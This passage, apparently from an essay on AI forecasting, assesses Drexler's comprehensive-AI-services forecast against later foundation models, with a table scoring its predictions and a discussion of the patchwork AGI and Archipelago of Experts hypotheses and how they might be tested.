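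His first reason was that many complex tasks don't divide cleanly. For example, while writing his comments, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through reading and conversation and kept revising as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that writes the comments.

Ngo accepted that an AGI might have modules, but he doubted that people would be able to understand their functions and interfaces, because training may find more effective ways to divide the work. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of addition supports this doubt, since it used two identifiable paths that a programmer would be unlikely to design.

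Ngo's second reason was that people use the same mental abilities for most of their tasks. If a legal service and a medical service both need to read, reason and learn quickly, it may be more efficient to build one system with those abilities. He also expected that any service that combined the others would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans. The specialised services would then depend on a component that was general and possibly dangerous.

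Hanson replied by citing the history of firms and software. Most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would grow into the giant monopolies that Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce. Economists explain the size of firms partly by how they choose between making and buying what they need. A carmaker tends to make a part itself if the part must fit closely with its main design, or if a contract with a supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise, buying is usually more efficient. Hanson added that beginners in programming typically overestimate how easy it is to build large unstructured systems, and that even the best machine-learning systems had a lot of structure.

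This is a good answer to anyone who expects one enormous network to do everything without tools or internal divisions, but it is much weaker against the argument from shared abilities. Drexler gave the slow pace of human learning as one reason why people specialise, and expected similar pressures in machine learning. Every employee has to learn to read separately, and nobody lives long enough to master every profession. But a developer can train one model to read and then copy it for as many services as customers want.

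### What the forecast got right and wrong

The report's main omission was the foundation model, which developers train on a very broad range of material and then adapt to many tasks. Language models are the best-known kind. Drexler published the report just before people began to see from language models how useful this approach could be.

Foundation models can make it cheaper to build many specialised systems. If training a separate system costs $10 million per task, while a foundation model costs $1 billion to train and $100,000 per task to adapt, the foundation model is cheaper for more than 101 tasks. For 1,000 tasks, it costs $1.1 billion in total instead of $10 billion.

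Foundation models also change when automation happens. With separate systems, developers would automate the most profitable tasks first and reach the others gradually. With a foundation model, they pay most of the cost before automating anything, and many tasks may then become affordable to automate at about the same time. In practice the change is more gradual, because each generation of models is only somewhat more general than the last.

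Drexler has since acknowledged that he expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and that language models turned out very differently. He had argued that putting every ability into one system would be too complex to be worthwhile, and he now thinks language models significantly weaken that argument but don't settle the question. He thinks his abstract model of AI as a set of services still fits well, because developers can use instructions or further training to give a general model a specialised role.

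His main claims have fared unevenly:

| Part of the forecast | What had happened by 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches people as services | Companies sell access to models that perform tasks on request | Right, but not a difficult prediction |
| Separate specialised systems supply most abilities | One language model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions | Mostly wrong |
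| Broad systems coordinate narrower ones | Models call calculators, search tools and proof checkers, but many teams use copies of one model | Right about tools, less so about models |
| Systems learn during development and not during use | A model's weights usually stay fixed in use, but it can still work out an unfamiliar game from what happens in it | Half right |
| AI helps to develop AI | Models write code and produce training data for other models | Right so far |
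| General agents add little value | Companies sell agents built on general models, but these don't normally retrain themselves in use | Wrong about generality, unsettled about self-modification |

Tasks are also matched to services in a different way. With the Model Context Protocol, a language model chooses the tool, so the component that connects the specialists is the most general one, much as Ngo expected.

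Drexler cited a 2017 translation system as evidence that even systems trained on a single task learn to divide labour. The system's components, called experts, had specialised in particular aspects of meaning and grammar without anyone assigning those roles. Later studies of mixture-of-experts models found that many experts do several unrelated jobs, so the translation system is weaker evidence for recognisable specialists than it seemed.

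Shah's expectation that integrated systems would overtake structured ones has proved more accurate. This happened in speech recognition, and Gemini 3.1 Pro soon outperformed Johan Land's puzzle-solving system. However, developers can often still get some improvement by building a new system around the newer model.

Part of Drexler's forecast is hard to test. He defined "comprehensive" to mean practically the same as "general" in AGI, and his collection of services includes one that can develop any that are missing. A language model that does everything could therefore count as one more service. Ngo complained that Drexler had replaced the vague idea of AGI with an equally vague idea of a service. It is more useful to test his prediction that specialised systems, developed separately and then combined, would provide most general capability. Foundation models are strong evidence against that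 prediction so far.

Drexler's recommendation has held up better than his prediction. A company can still give a model a narrow job, a few tools and only the information it needs. But a narrow job doesn't limit the model's abilities. A general model used to translate letters may still be able to write a computer virus, which a system trained only to translate letters can't do.

Foundation models also weaken the checks that Drexler hoped services would provide on one another. Services adapted from the same model may miss the same errors, as the agents in a team of copies probably do.

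### Patchwork AGI and the archipelago of experts

In December 2025, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, which revives part of Drexler's forecast and applies it to language-model agents. They suggest that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills and tools, none of which is generally intelligent alone. The agents can be adapted foundation models, so nobody would need to train a separate system from scratch for every task.

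They propose to test for this by looking for things that a network can do and none of its members can. Comparing the network with its best member is not enough. Suppose three agents attempt 100 tasks and solve 50, 40 and 30 of them, with 70 tasks solved by at least one agent. A program that sent each task to the right agent could solve 70, 20 more than the best member, without any agent helping another. If the network solves 80, it has solved at least ten tasks that no member solved alone.

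Even those ten could be due to luck or extra computation. An agent with a one in ten chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 88 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. A fair test would give each member the same tools and as many tokens as the whole network uses, and would judge members and network by the same rules for repeated attempts.

The patchwork hypothesis would be wrong if a single model with ordinary tools reached general capability before any network of less general agents did. It would also lose much of its support if the networks' advantage usually disappeared when budgets were equal, or if copies of one strong model did as well as agents with different skills. The mixed teams that Kim and colleagues tested provide some evidence against the hypothesis, but it isn't decisive because the team members were not real specialists.

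*AGI as an Archipelago of Experts*, from March 2026, is instead about what general intelligence is. It compares general intelligence to a group of islands, each an area of specialised competence, with no general principle that unites them. It bases its argument on human expertise, much of which consists of patterns learned in one field. For example, chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. If people with such limited skills count as intelligent, a machine made of many narrow experts might too.

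Unlike the patchwork hypothesis, this proposal doesn't depend on whether a network or a single model comes first, because one trained model could contain all the islands. Evidence against it would have to show that training in one field improves skill in another, such as mathematics improving legal reasoning, or that removing one part damages many unrelated skills. The shared units and the workspace that researchers have found in language models already fit poorly with isolated islands.

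Success at unfamiliar tasks is harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions, which looks like a general ability to learn. Someone who sees the model as a collection of separate narrow skills could reply that it combined thousands of narrow patterns from other games and puzzles. Researchers could test this by disabling the parts of the model that are most active in one kind of game. If its performance fell only in similar games, the result would support the narrow-skills view. If it became worse at learning almost anything new, the result would show that its skills are connected.
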